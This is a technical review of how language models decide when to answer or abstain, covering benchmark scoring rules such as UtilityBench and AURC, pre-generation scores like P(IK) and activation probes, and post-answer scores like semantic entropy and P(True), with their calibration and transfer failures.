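Two models can get the same overall score while behaving differently, as a comparison of two Anthropic models by Artificial Analysis (2026) shows. Claude Fable 5.1 and its predecessor, Fable 5, had level overall scores, but Fable 5.1 had both higher accuracy (67.2 against 65.4 percent) and a higher hallucination rate (72.6 against 63.6 percent). Multiplying each hallucination rate by the share of questions not answered correctly gives wrong answers on 23.8 percent of all questions for Fable 5.1 and 22.0 percent for Fable 5. Fable 5.1 therefore gave 1.8 percentage points more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones, which cancel when a wrong answer loses 1 point. If a wrong answer lost 3 points, Fable 5 would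 be ahead, at −0.6 against −4.2.

Version 1.1 followed in October 2026. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it has 3,000 questions, and the company removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had already made public. Its scores are not comparable with those from the first version. Claude Fable 5.2 leads at its highest effort setting, with an overall score of 67 and an accuracy of 79 percent. Those figures imply that it gets about 12 percent of all questions wrong, for a hallucination rate of roughly 57 percent. Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort has the lowest hallucination rate, 4 percent.

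The company also includes the benchmark in its general ranking, the Intelligence Index, which comes closer to what Kalai and colleagues want than a standalone test does. Accuracy makes up 10 percent of the index, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up 5 percent. With these weights, a model can lose points by answering more questions correctly. Fable 5.2's results correspond to about 2,370 right answers, 360 wrong ones and 270 questions it declined or answered partially, which give it 10.0 of the 15 available points. If it had answered those 270 correctly as well, its accuracy would have risen to 88 percent. But every remaining failure would have been a wrong answer, so its hallucination rate would have been 100 percent and its total would have dropped to 8.8. The percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones would have risen from 67 to 76.

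### When some errors cost more than others

A fixed penalty for wrong answers treats an error in a practice algebra problem the same as a wrong medication dose. *UtilityBench* instead sets a separate penalty for each of its 15,000 questions, half of which a model should refuse. Language models picked, from four questions at a time, the ones where a wrong answer would do the most and the least harm. A statistical model converted those choices into penalties from 0.07 to 105, with a median of 2. On a sample of 1,500 questions, the resulting ranking of questions correlated at 0.71 with one based on human judgements, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

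A right answer or a justified refusal earns 1 point. A wrong answer loses the question's cost, L, and an unnecessary refusal loses C, which is normally 2. For a question that can be answered, answering pays when p − (1 − p)L is at least −C, or

p ≥ (L − C) / (1 + L)

When C is 0, this is the earlier rule with k equal to L. When C is 2, the break-even confidence is 50 percent if L, the penalty for a wrong answer, is 5, and 97 percent if L is 105. If L is 2 or less, the break-even confidence is zero or below, so even this benchmark rewards blind guessing on those answerable questions, because the penalty for refusing them is at least as large as the penalty for getting them wrong.

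*UtilityBench* shows that two systems with the same AURC can differ in usefulness. Suppose the errors in fourth and seventh place among the ten ranked answers are a wrong football score, with a penalty of 1 point, and a wrong drug dose, with a penalty of 20. System S assigns higher confidence to the football score and ranks it fourth. System T gives the same ten answers but ranks the dose fourth and the football score seventh.

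The order of right and wrong answers is the same for both, so their AURC is too. But at half coverage, S has given four right answers and the football error, for 4 − 1 = 3 points, while T has given four right answers and the wrong dose, for 4 − 20 = −16. (Their abstentions cost the same, so they don't affect the comparison.) The systems differ in this way at four, five and six answers and are equal everywhere else. If errors with costs L₁ < L₂ occupy ranks r < s among n answers, putting the cheaper one first increases the area under the curve of average utility against coverage by

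(s − r) × (L₂ − L₁) / n²

Here that is 3 × 19 / 100 = 0.57. The increase is positive whenever the costs differ, which proves the claim.

AURC can rank the less useful system higher. If system S gets the football score ranked fourth right and the dose ranked seventh wrong, and system T gets the score wrong and the dose right, S has the better AURC because its error comes later. But T has the larger area under the utility curve if the penalty for a wrong dose is more than about 2.7 points.

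The proof applies to any measure based only on the order of right and wrong answers, including AUROC, but it doesn't show how often the problem matters in practice. The benchmark's results for 20 models offer only indirect evidence of that. Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.5 Plus and MiMo V2.5 each answered about 61 percent of the answerable questions correctly, yet their utility scores (from 0 to 1) were 0.82, 0.76 and 0.75. They also correctly refused different shares of the other questions (90, 88 and 82 percent), so the penalties for their errors can't explain the whole gap. The ranking also depends on C, the penalty for refusing. It is fairly stable for C between 0.5 and 4, but changes substantially from 16 upwards.

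Subramani and colleagues avoid choosing one set of rewards and penalties by averaging a system's utility, relative to a perfect selector's, over every break-even confidence from 0 to 1. This gives low-stakes and high-stakes uses equal weight, which may not match any particular application. Scores also need careful interpretation, because when half of a model's answers are right, an estimator that gives every answer a confidence of 0.5 still scores 0.75 out of 1.

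## Deciding before the answer is written

A pre-generation method scores each prompt before the model writes any of its answer. The designer can ask the model for this score or train a predictor of success, which can be an extra output on the model, a separate probe, or a fine-tuned pair of tokens.

### Asking the model whether it can answer

The method that takes the fewest resources needs no training. The system adds an instruction to the question telling the model to reply only "Yes" or "No" to whether it can answer, as in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025). It then computes a score by dividing the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of both words, rather than using the reply itself. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, the score is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75.

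A model can also estimate its chance of success as a percentage, but these estimates tend to be too high. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Llama, GPT and Claude models estimated their chances on 1,140 Python tasks before trying them, and every model overestimated its success rate. *Blind Spots* (2026) found the same for tasks that an AI agent carries out in a computer terminal. GLM-5.2, the least overconfident model, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, and the small Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its own by 38. On a harder set of tasks, all the models lowered their estimates, but by less than their success rates fell. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues describe agents that predicted a 77 percent success rate but succeeded 22 percent of the time.

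These estimates often rank questions poorly, although estimates that are all too high can still rank them well. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) asked six open models to give their confidence as a percentage before answering each question in TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. The AUROC ranged from 0.50 (chance) to 0.64. The method did much better with Llama 3.3 70B on sums such as 5 plus 2, where the AUROC was 0.91.

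### A trained score for "I know"

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models to produce the score directly and called it P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. For each TriviaQA question, they sampled 30 answers at temperature 1 and graded them. If 20 were right, they included the question in the training data 20 times labelled "I know" and 10 times labelled "I don't know", so its target was in effect two thirds.

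The score comes from a value head, a small extra output attached to the network, at the last token of the question. Training adjusts the whole model along with the head. The largest model had 52 billion parameters, and its AUROC shows how far the score carries over to other tasks:

| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, passage completion and Python |
|---|---|---|
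| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Missing last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Word problems (GSM8K) | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Neither version was trained on GSM8K, so the GSM8K row at the bottom measures transfer for both. Transfer hurt calibration more than it hurt ranking. The trivia-trained scores were mostly too low on unfamiliar tasks, and on LAMBADA they were low for nearly every question, so a threshold chosen on trivia would have rejected far too many questions.

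P(IK) also depends on information in the prompt. For the question of which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the score was 18 percent. It rose to 78 percent when Kadavath and colleagues put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, although the training questions had come without such articles. Hints for word problems also raised the score, though hints that led to a wrong answer raised it less than good ones.

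### Probes on the prompt's activations

A probe leaves the language model unchanged. The one in *No Answer Needed* is about as simple as a probe can be. The model answers each trivia question at temperature zero, and the researchers save its activations at the question's last token. They average the activations for the questions it got right (μ₁) and for those it got wrong (μ₀). The difference, w = μ₁ − μ₀, is a direction in the space of activations, and a new question with activations h gets the score

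(h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

where μ is the midpoint between the two averages. The score measures how far the question lies towards the "right" side. It isn't a probability, but it can rank questions. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got robust results from 160 training questions, and 2,560 did as well as the full set of 48,540.

In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues instead fit their weighted sums of activations on mathematics and programming problems, and keep the layer and token position that do best on validation data. They fit some to predict the share of sampled answers that are right, using 50 samples for the smaller models and five for the largest, and others to predict whether the most common of five answers is right.

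They also trained two simple predictors to test how much could be predicted from the wording alone. One used the question's length and the other used its words, with more weight for rarer words. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the majority-of-five label, the AUROC on MATH, a set of competition problems, was 0.85 for the probe, 0.76 for the words and 0.68 for the length. The corresponding figures on GSM8K were 0.78, 0.57 and 0.59. Vocabulary alone can therefore account for much of the probe's performance on MATH, but little of it on GSM8K, where the problems are more uniform.

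The paper also reports that success becomes harder to predict when the model reasons for longer. GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, has three reasoning settings, and the probe's average AUROC falls from 0.78 at the lowest to 0.64 at the highest. That average gives equal weight to MATH (5,000 test problems), GSM8K (1,319) and the 2025 AIME, a competition with only 30 problems. AUROC does not fall on MATH. It falls from 0.73 to 0.38 on the AIME, but the model got only two problems wrong at the highest setting, so the 0.38 depends entirely on where the probe ranked those two. The drop from 0.79 to 0.69 on 2,975 problems from the AMC, a competition for school students, is better evidence of a decline.

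### Answer and abstain tokens

The fourth method fine-tunes the language model to begin its reply with one of two tokens, one for answering and one for abstaining. The fine-tuning commonly uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Davidov and colleagues use such a model as one of their baselines. They compare the scores it gives the two tokens, as with "yes" and "no", instead of letting it emit one, so they can set any threshold. In their mathematics tests, both this method and asking the yes/no question without fine-tuning often did little better than abstaining at random, and a probe on the prompt did better.

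A similar method works better in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (Li, Shung and Stadie, 2026). The models choose between a token for answering and one for seeking more information. The training target is the share of sampled answers that are correct, rather than whether a single answer is correct. Each clinical case appears several times with different evidence, such as the patient's history with and without the scans. Training raised Kimi K2.6's AUROC on emergency-department cases from 0.69 to 0.84.

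Fine-tuning also lowered the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, from 0.219 to 0.105. Just rescaling the untrained scores lowered it to 0.124 without changing their order. Most of the improvement therefore came from better calibration, which doesn't require fine-tuning, but only fine-tuning improved the ranking.

Fine-tuning can damage the ability that the score is supposed to predict. When Yang and colleagues trained all the weights of six models on "solve" or "delegate" labels alone, the models kept on average only 34 percent of their original performance in mathematics. The two models they trained with LoRA kept about 99 and 100 percent. Their most accurate version, trained by reinforcement learning, also kept its ability, but it writes about 151 tokens of reasoning before it decides, which takes less computation than a full solution.

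### Difficulty, topic or the model's own ability

A score that predicts success might reflect how hard a question is for anyone, what it is about, or what this particular model can do. The distinction hardly matters on familiar questions. But if a model is good at geography and bad at sport, a probe can predict success well just by recognising the topic, and it may be useless when all the questions are about sport.

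*No Answer Needed* tests this by training on trivia and testing on other subjects. It compares the probe with an "assessor", a classifier that uses a general-purpose embedding of the question's text and not the model's activations. On trivia, the assessor has the higher AUROC for five of the six models, but on new subjects the probe usually does. On questions about which country a city is in, the probe scores between 0.73 and 0.88 and the assessor between 0.66 and 0.71. The activations therefore seem to contain information about the model's knowledge that the text alone does not.

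These scores may largely reflect how familiar the model is with the subject. Of the birth-year questions that one model answered correctly, those about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein had the highest scores. Some models replied "I don't know" to questions even though the prompt demanded an answer, and those questions had even lower scores than the ones the models got wrong.

The trivia-trained probe failed on GSM8K, with an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.60, and training it on more trivia questions did not help. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset did reasonably well, so the trivia probe's problem was transfer. Probes trained on the narrower datasets mostly pointed in unrelated directions, which Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take as a sign that some had learned cues specific to their dataset.

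Probes transfer unevenly even between mathematics datasets. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a probe trained on MATH has an AUROC of 0.72 on GSM8K, not far below the 0.77 of a probe trained on GSM8K. For GPT-OSS-20B at its medium setting, a probe trained on GSM8K has an AUROC of 0.54 on MATH, compared with 0.85 for a probe trained on MATH. Designers would need to test a probe on new kinds of problems before using it on them.

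Kadavath and colleagues tried to separate a model's self-knowledge from the general difficulty of the questions. They compared two models of the same size, A and B, trained on different text, using trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 46 percent on the questions only A got right and 41 percent on those only B got right. Model B's averages were 41 and 48 percent. Each model's average was therefore higher on the questions it alone got right, but only by five percentage points for A and seven for B.

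The AMC problems come with difficulty ratings based on students' results. Linear probes in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* predicted the order of these ratings with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87, where 1 means the same order. For the model's own success rate, the correlation was only 0.40 to 0.64. Noisy labels may explain some of the gap, since each success rate for GPT-OSS-20B is based on five samples. Still, at every reasoning setting, a probe trained on the model's own results predicted its failures better than the human ratings did.

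Some questions may still be hard for most language models. In *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026), probes for problem difficulty ranked problems almost identically in four models, with correlations of at least 0.93, and surface features of the text explained about half the variation in the probes' output. Together, the studies suggest that prompt scores mostly reflect how hard a question is for models in general, with a smaller part specific to the model being tested.

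### The limit on what a prompt can tell

Even a perfect score has a limit if the model samples its answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. Each sampled answer has a 0.9 chance of being right on 50 of them and a 0.5 chance on the other 50. On average, the model gets 45 + 25 = 70 right.

A perfect predictor gives every question its true chance of being answered correctly, 0.9 or 0.5. At half coverage, the system answers the 50 easier questions and gets 45 right on average, for a selective accuracy of 90 percent. Answering fewer questions doesn't raise the expected accuracy, because the easier questions all have the same score and which ones the system gets wrong depends on a random draw that happens later, during generation.

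A perfect judge of finished answers works after the draw. It can pass on the 70 right answers and withhold the 30 wrong ones:

| Coverage | Perfect predictor, from the prompt | Perfect judge of finished answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 100% |
| 50% | 90% | 100% |
| 70% | 79% | 100% |
| 100% | 70% | 70% |

(At 70 percent coverage, the predictor has to let through 20 of the harder questions, of which ten come out right, so the total is 55 out of 70.)

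Let p(x) be the chance that a newly sampled answer to prompt x is right. The best rule based on prompts alone answers the questions with the highest p(x). Its expected selective accuracy is the average p(x) over those questions, so it cannot exceed the highest p(x) in the test. If every p(x) is 0 or 1, the predictor does as well as the judge. The more questions the model gets right on some samples and wrong on others, the further the predictor's selective accuracy falls below the judge's.

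The limit also affects AUROC. The 70 right and 30 wrong answers form 2,100 pairs. The perfect predictor orders 45 × 25 = 1,125 of them correctly and 25 × 5 = 125 wrongly, and ties the other 850. Counting each tie as half a correct pair gives an AUROC of 1,550 / 2,100, or 0.74. A prompt score with an AUROC of 0.74 may therefore be mediocre or perfect, depending on how much the model's answers vary.

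For the same reason, AUROCs are comparable only if they are computed with the same label. If the label is whether at least three of five answers are right, the perfect predictor reaches 0.82 on these 100 questions, because repetition cancels some of the luck. In the P(IK) results, a question counts as known when more than half of 30 samples are right, which removes most of the luck except on questions the model answers correctly about half the time. A score with an AUROC of 0.86 on that label may not separate single right and wrong answers equally well.

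### When the same prompt always gives the same answer

At temperature zero, the model doesn't sample, so the prompt determines the whole answer, apart from small numerical differences between runs, and every p(x) is 0 or 1. If the model then gets 70 of the 100 questions right, an ideal predictor could match the judge, with 100 percent selective accuracy at up to 70 percent coverage.

That outcome is hard to extract from the activations. One sure way is to run the model to the end, but a pre-generation method is meant to avoid that. In the clip problem, the prompt determines whether the model will double 48 instead of halving it. But the model may not compute that step until it has written several lines, in which case no probe can find the mistake in the activations at the end of the prompt. Davidov and colleagues note that one can often tell little from the prompt about which path the reasoning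 will take, even when decoding is deterministic.

The probe in *No Answer Needed* reached only 0.73 to 0.83 on trivia, although success on short factual questions should be easier to predict because the model has little to work out while answering. The paper used temperature zero throughout, so sampling randomness can't explain the result. Either the model's internal state did not yet indicate whether the answer would be right, or a single direction was too crude to detect it.

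There is less evidence from reasoning tasks. Lugoloobi and colleagues write that success at temperature zero is generally easier to predict than success by majority vote, but their results show this for only one of three models. Majority voting also removes some randomness, so the comparison is weak evidence about determinism itself. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) makes a more direct comparison, but only for one model on one logic task, where the prompt predicted little beyond the difficulty of the question and the first tokens of reasoning predicted more.

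### Where an early decision pays off

Deciding early is most useful when refused questions go to a stronger model, because it saves the system from generating two answers to the same question. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested this setup by giving a problem to Qwen2.5-Math-7B if that model's predicted chance of success was at least 0.6, and otherwise to GPT-OSS-20B at the medium setting. The pair matched the larger model's accuracy of about 91 percent at 17 percent lower cost.

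They also built a router that chooses among five options, two small models and the three settings of GPT-OSS-20B. Each option has its own probe, and the router picks the one with the highest value of

predicted chance of success − λ × cost

where a larger λ puts more weight on saving money. On MATH, the router got 92.1 percent right for $12.56, while GPT-OSS-20B at its highest setting got 92.0 percent for $40. The paper describes this as a saving of about 70 percent. Compared with the medium setting, which got 91.4 percent for $11.78, the gain is much smaller. On GSM8K, the cheapest way to reach 94.5 percent was to send everything to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the router could only match it at a slightly higher price. Routing pays when the stronger model is clearly better on some problems and the probe can tell which ones.

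Another router measured how well five sampled answers from each option agreed, so it had to generate all of them before choosing. It reached 92.4 percent on MATH, barely more than the probe-based router, and cost $77.88.

In other uses, the decision has to come first for reasons besides cost. The clinical models of Li and colleagues use the score to decide whether to name a diagnosis or ask for another test. *Blind Spots* lists choices an agent makes before it acts, such as how many steps to allow itself or whether to pass the task to a stronger model. If an agent has already changed files on a user's computer, withholding its final report does not undo the changes.

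## Deciding after the answer is written

There are six common ways to score a finished answer, and one question can illustrate them all. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets. The model sometimes answers correctly with "KRAS G12C", a mutant protein, and sometimes incorrectly with "KRAS G12D", a different mutant. Suppose it has just answered "KRAS G12D". The scores below are invented for illustration.

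### Six scores for one answer

The mean log-probability uses only numbers the model has already computed. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.90, 0.99 and 0.55, the average of their logarithms is −0.24, which corresponds to a geometric mean of 0.79 per token. The probability of the whole sequence is the product of the three, 0.49. Averaging keeps long answers from scoring low merely because they are long, though Farquhar and colleagues say it has little theoretical justification.

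Averaging can also hide uncertainty about one token among several easy ones. If the model writes a full sentence, adding four nearly certain tokens, the typical probability rises to 0.90, although the model is no surer of the letter D. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) scored only the tokens of the exact answer and took the lowest value instead of the mean. This raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.75 on trivia questions with Mistral 7B.

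Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True) in the same work as P(IK). The system shows the model the question and its proposed answer in a new prompt and asks whether the answer is true or false. As in the "Yes" or "No" method used before answering, the score is the first probability divided by the sum of the two, so 0.63 for "True" and 0.27 for "False" give 0.70. Without worked examples in the prompt, most scores were close to 0.5 and poorly calibrated, and adding 20 examples helped. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, though less with long answers such as programs.

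The system can ask the model to state how confident it is in its answer. Kumaran and colleagues have the model choose from ten confidence classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". This method works even when a company gives access only to the model's text output.

To measure sample agreement, the system generates more answers to the same question and counts how many match the one it is scoring. If five of ten are G12D, four are G12C and one is EGFR, a different protein, the score for G12D is 0.5.

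Semantic entropy uses the same samples but measures how widely their meanings are spread:

1. The system samples, say, ten answers.
2. It groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which a language model judges. "KRAS G12D" and "It targets the G12D mutant of KRAS" go into one group.
3. It takes each group's share of the samples, p, and computes the entropy, −Σ p ln p.

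For groups of five, four and one, the entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.94. Ten answers with the same meaning would give 0, and ten different meanings would give 2.30. The system abstains when the entropy is high. Grouping by meaning matters because five different wordings of the G12D answer, counted separately, would raise the entropy to 1.75. The original method weights answers by their token probabilities, but Farquhar and colleagues found that simple counting works about as well.

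Agreement depends on which answer the model gives, whereas semantic entropy is the same for every answer to a question. If the model had answered G12C, its agreement would be 0.4 instead of 0.5, but the entropy would still be 0.94. Semantic entropy therefore can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. Scores based on the prompt have the same limit, which matters when the system samples the answers it gives. Most tests avoid this problem by scoring a single answer generated at or near temperature zero.

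The sixth method is a probe on the model's activations as it writes its answer. Researchers train it the same way as a probe on the prompt. The probe's performance depends heavily on which token it uses. On mathematics questions with Mistral 7B, Orgad and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.74 from the last token of the response and 0.92 from the last token of the exact answer. Finding that token takes an extra step, which they did with another language model.

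| Estimator | What it requires | Extra work for each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean log-probability | Token probabilities | Almost none |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | One more pass over question and answer |
| Stated confidence | Text only | A few tokens, sometimes in a separate pass |
| Sample agreement | Text only | Often about ten more answers |
| Semantic entropy | Text and a model that compares meanings | Often about ten more answers, plus the comparisons |
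| Probe | Activations and answers marked right or wrong | A very small calculation |

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, timed some of these methods on one graphics processor. Generating an answer to a mathematics problem took 0.372 seconds on average, a probe added 0.0002 seconds, and measuring agreement among ten answers took 3.2 seconds. Sampling the answers used to train the probe took 14 hours, while the training itself took 15 seconds. They avoided the sampling by reusing answers that the model had produced, and a program had marked, during the model's own training in mathematics.

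### How the estimators rank

In 2024, semantic entropy looked like the clear winner. Over 30 combinations of model and task, Farquhar and colleagues reported an average AUROC of 0.79 for it and about 0.70 for P(True), for entropy without grouping, and for a classifier trained on activations. Later results are more mixed. Ni and colleagues compared estimators on Qwen3-8B after training it on mathematics, with five mathematics tests and five sets of factual questions:

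| Estimator | Average AUROC, mathematics | Average AUROC, factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Sample agreement | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| P(True) | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Token probability | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Stated confidence | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Probe trained on the final model's answers | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Probe trained on answers from throughout the model's training | 0.90 | 0.73 |

The probes were trained only on mathematics, so the right-hand column shows how well they transfer. The ordinary probe beats P(True) on mathematics but not on factual questions, which fits Orgad and colleagues' finding that probes transfer only between tasks that need similar skills. The mathematics averages give two competitions with 30 problems each the same weight as a test with 500, so small gaps in the mathematics column mean little.

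Stated confidence comes last in both columns. A model may need to be fairly large to judge its own answers. In *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), a Llama model with one billion parameters reached an AUROC of 0.77 with semantic entropy on one dataset, but only 0.60 with stated confidence and 0.52 with P(True). On a harder dataset, all three were close to chance. *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026) reports that, for models that take audio as input, semantic entropy and P(True) generally beat scores based on token probabilities, though the ranking was less stable on tests of trustworthiness.

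Zhang and colleagues ran the most controlled comparison, testing three models (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B) on each of three factual datasets (Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA). Each model gave one answer per question at temperature zero, so every estimator ranked the same answers. The researchers set the coverage to match that of a model trained to abstain, about 56 percent on average. With log-probability as the estimator, 59.5 percent of the withheld answers were wrong, compared with 74.8 percent for P(True) and 84.6 percent for semantic entropy.

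The results imply that about 55 percent of all the answers were wrong, so withholding answers based on log-probability did little better than withholding them at random. With the two Qwen models on PopQA, it did slightly worse.

Semantic entropy and the probe performed similarly. At the same coverage, 31.3 percent of the answers given were wrong with semantic entropy and 31.5 percent with the probe, and the better method varied by setting.

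### When training makes a model more accurate

Zhang and colleagues then trained the models for accuracy alone, using reinforcement learning that rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones. Accuracy rose in all nine settings, by 2.4 to 5.9 percentage points. But the models' confidence signals often became less informative, especially in Llama, where log-probability, P(True) and semantic entropy all became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. A probe refitted to the trained model kept most of its ability to separate them.

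The effect on selective risk, the percentage of given answers that are wrong, varies by setting:

| Setting and coverage | Semantic entropy, before → after training | Probe, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, PopQA, 20% | 33.2 → 23.4 | 34.3 → 29.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, Natural Questions, 50% | 41.1 → 40.8 | 41.3 → 33.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA, 74% | 7.1 → 9.7 | 8.2 → 6.0 |
| Average of all nine settings, 56% | 31.3 → 27.4 | 31.5 → 26.0 |

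After training, the model in the Llama row answers more questions correctly, but a system using semantic entropy gives a higher share of wrong answers than before because it is worse at choosing which answers to withhold. On PopQA with Qwen2.5-7B, semantic entropy is still the better choice.

The loss may occur partly because reinforcement learning narrows the range of answers a model gives. Kadavath and colleagues suggested this about an assistant trained on human ratings, whose probabilities were badly calibrated until they were rescaled. If training makes samples agree more often whether or not they are right, agreement becomes weaker evidence that an answer is correct. Developers who update a model therefore need to retest its confidence estimator, and refit the estimator if it is a probe.

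### The same error in every sample

Agreement and semantic entropy detect errors that vary from sample to sample, but not errors the model repeats. If the model gave the wrong answer "KRAS G12D" in all ten samples, agreement would be 1 and semantic entropy 0, the same scores as for a correct answer given every time.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much this matters. They called an error consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the model's wrong answer. They then tested each estimator on right answers mixed with consistent errors only, and on right answers mixed with the other errors. The AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA were:

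| Estimator | Consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| P(True) | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| Probe | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Probe combined with a second model's probe | 0.85 | 0.95 |

When errors are consistent, semantic entropy drops from nearly the best single-model method to chance. Its definition almost guarantees this, because a consistent error has zero entropy and no correct answer can have less. The probe's performance drops much less, so the activations must contain some information about correctness that the samples don't.

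Larger models do not seem to make fewer consistent errors. In families of Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the number of consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly with size, while other errors became much rarer. Consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the mistakes in larger models, and a method that depends on disagreement will catch a smaller share of all mistakes.

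Different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error. Tan and colleagues therefore had a second model process the first model's answer and trained another probe on the second model's activations. A second model with 3 billion parameters helped, and one with 70 billion helped more, but the system has to run the second model as well as the first.

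Some consistent errors probably come from common human mistakes in the training text. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tests semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Wrong answers had slightly higher average entropy than right ones (0.115 against 0.060), but semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.58, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for probes.

These errors matter most for systems that have to be very reliable. When Ministral 8B answered biomedical questions in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, no threshold on an entropy-based score brought the error rate down to 15 percent at a useful coverage. The remaining wrong answers had some of the best scores, so a stricter threshold didn't remove them. Adding a probe on the prompt lowered the error rate further. The test covered only short answers from models with three to eight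 billion parameters.

### Models that approve their own answers

P(True) and stated confidence tend to be far too high. In the mathematics tests of Ni and colleagues, Qwen3-8B gave its own answers an average P(True) of 0.98, but 64 percent of them were right. On the 2025 AIME, the average was also 0.98 and only 35 percent were right. A system that answered whenever P(True) exceeded 0.9 would have returned most of the wrong answers.

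The score's ranking was much better than its values, with an AUROC of 0.93 on the same competition, so the score could still be useful with a threshold above 0.98.

These averages don't establish that a model favours an answer because it is its own. Kadavath and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They found that their models could tell right answers from wrong ones more easily in samples from smaller models than in their own samples. They suggest that a model may be overconfident about its own samples, or that those samples may be harder to judge because a model rarely writes an answer it can easily recognise as wrong.

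*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) argues that a model's stated confidence follows its willingness to give an answer more closely than whether the answer is right. Kumaran and colleagues found a similar pattern with four-option questions. GPT-4o's log-probability separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.90. Its stated confidence separated them less well, but it helped predict when the model would abstain even after they controlled for log-probability.

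### Long answers that are partly right

A single score suits an answer that makes a single claim. A biography may get the birthplace right but the university wrong, so neither "right" nor "wrong" describes the whole answer. Semantic entropy also fails when applied to the whole text, because two sampled biographies almost never mean exactly the same thing. One may describe the person's family and the other their career.

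Farquhar and colleagues split 21 biographies written by GPT-4 into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and the researchers computed the entropy over those answers and the original claim, then averaged it over the questions. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true. Each biography had about seven claims, so checking one takes at least 21 extra answers. But the system can then remove only the doubtful claims, so the user loses less than if it withheld the whole biography.

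Deciding whether two answers mean the same thing is hard even when they are short. In one example, sampled answers gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" or "1 October 1998". The method put them in separate groups and reported high entropy, although both were right.

Scores that take less computation also work less well on long answers. In *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), models wrote long replies to questions about images. Sampling methods ranked the replies best, and stated confidence was close to chance. P(True) was a compromise, taking twice the computation of a plain answer, while semantic entropy with ten samples took 11 times as much as a plain answer.

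### Whether longer reasoning helps

Reasoning models write a long trace before they answer, which might make their confidence more reliable. Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025), in *Is That Your Final Answer?*, tested two 32-billion-parameter models, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1, on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME. They varied the trace length from 500 to 8,000 tokens. If a model tried to stop early, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue, and they forced it to answer at the limit. The confidence score was the summed log-probability of the answer, which is always a three-digit number.

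With more reasoning, the models solved more problems, and R1's average confidence in its right answers rose. But at a high confidence threshold, selective accuracy sometimes fell, because the longer traces pushed more answers over the threshold. Suppose a model answers three problems with a short trace, all correctly, and 15 with a long trace, 13 of them correctly. Selective accuracy drops from 100 to 87 percent, but if a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, the score rises from 3 to 11. Jurayj and colleagues recommend reporting results under that penalty. Without abstention, R1 and s1 improved at a similar rate, but with a threshold of 0.95 and the penalty, R1 did substantially better at long reasoning budgets.

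The experiment shows that reasoning produces more confident right answers, but not that confidence ranks answers better after a longer trace. Coverage changed along with the budget, and 30 problems are too few to measure accuracy at low coverage.

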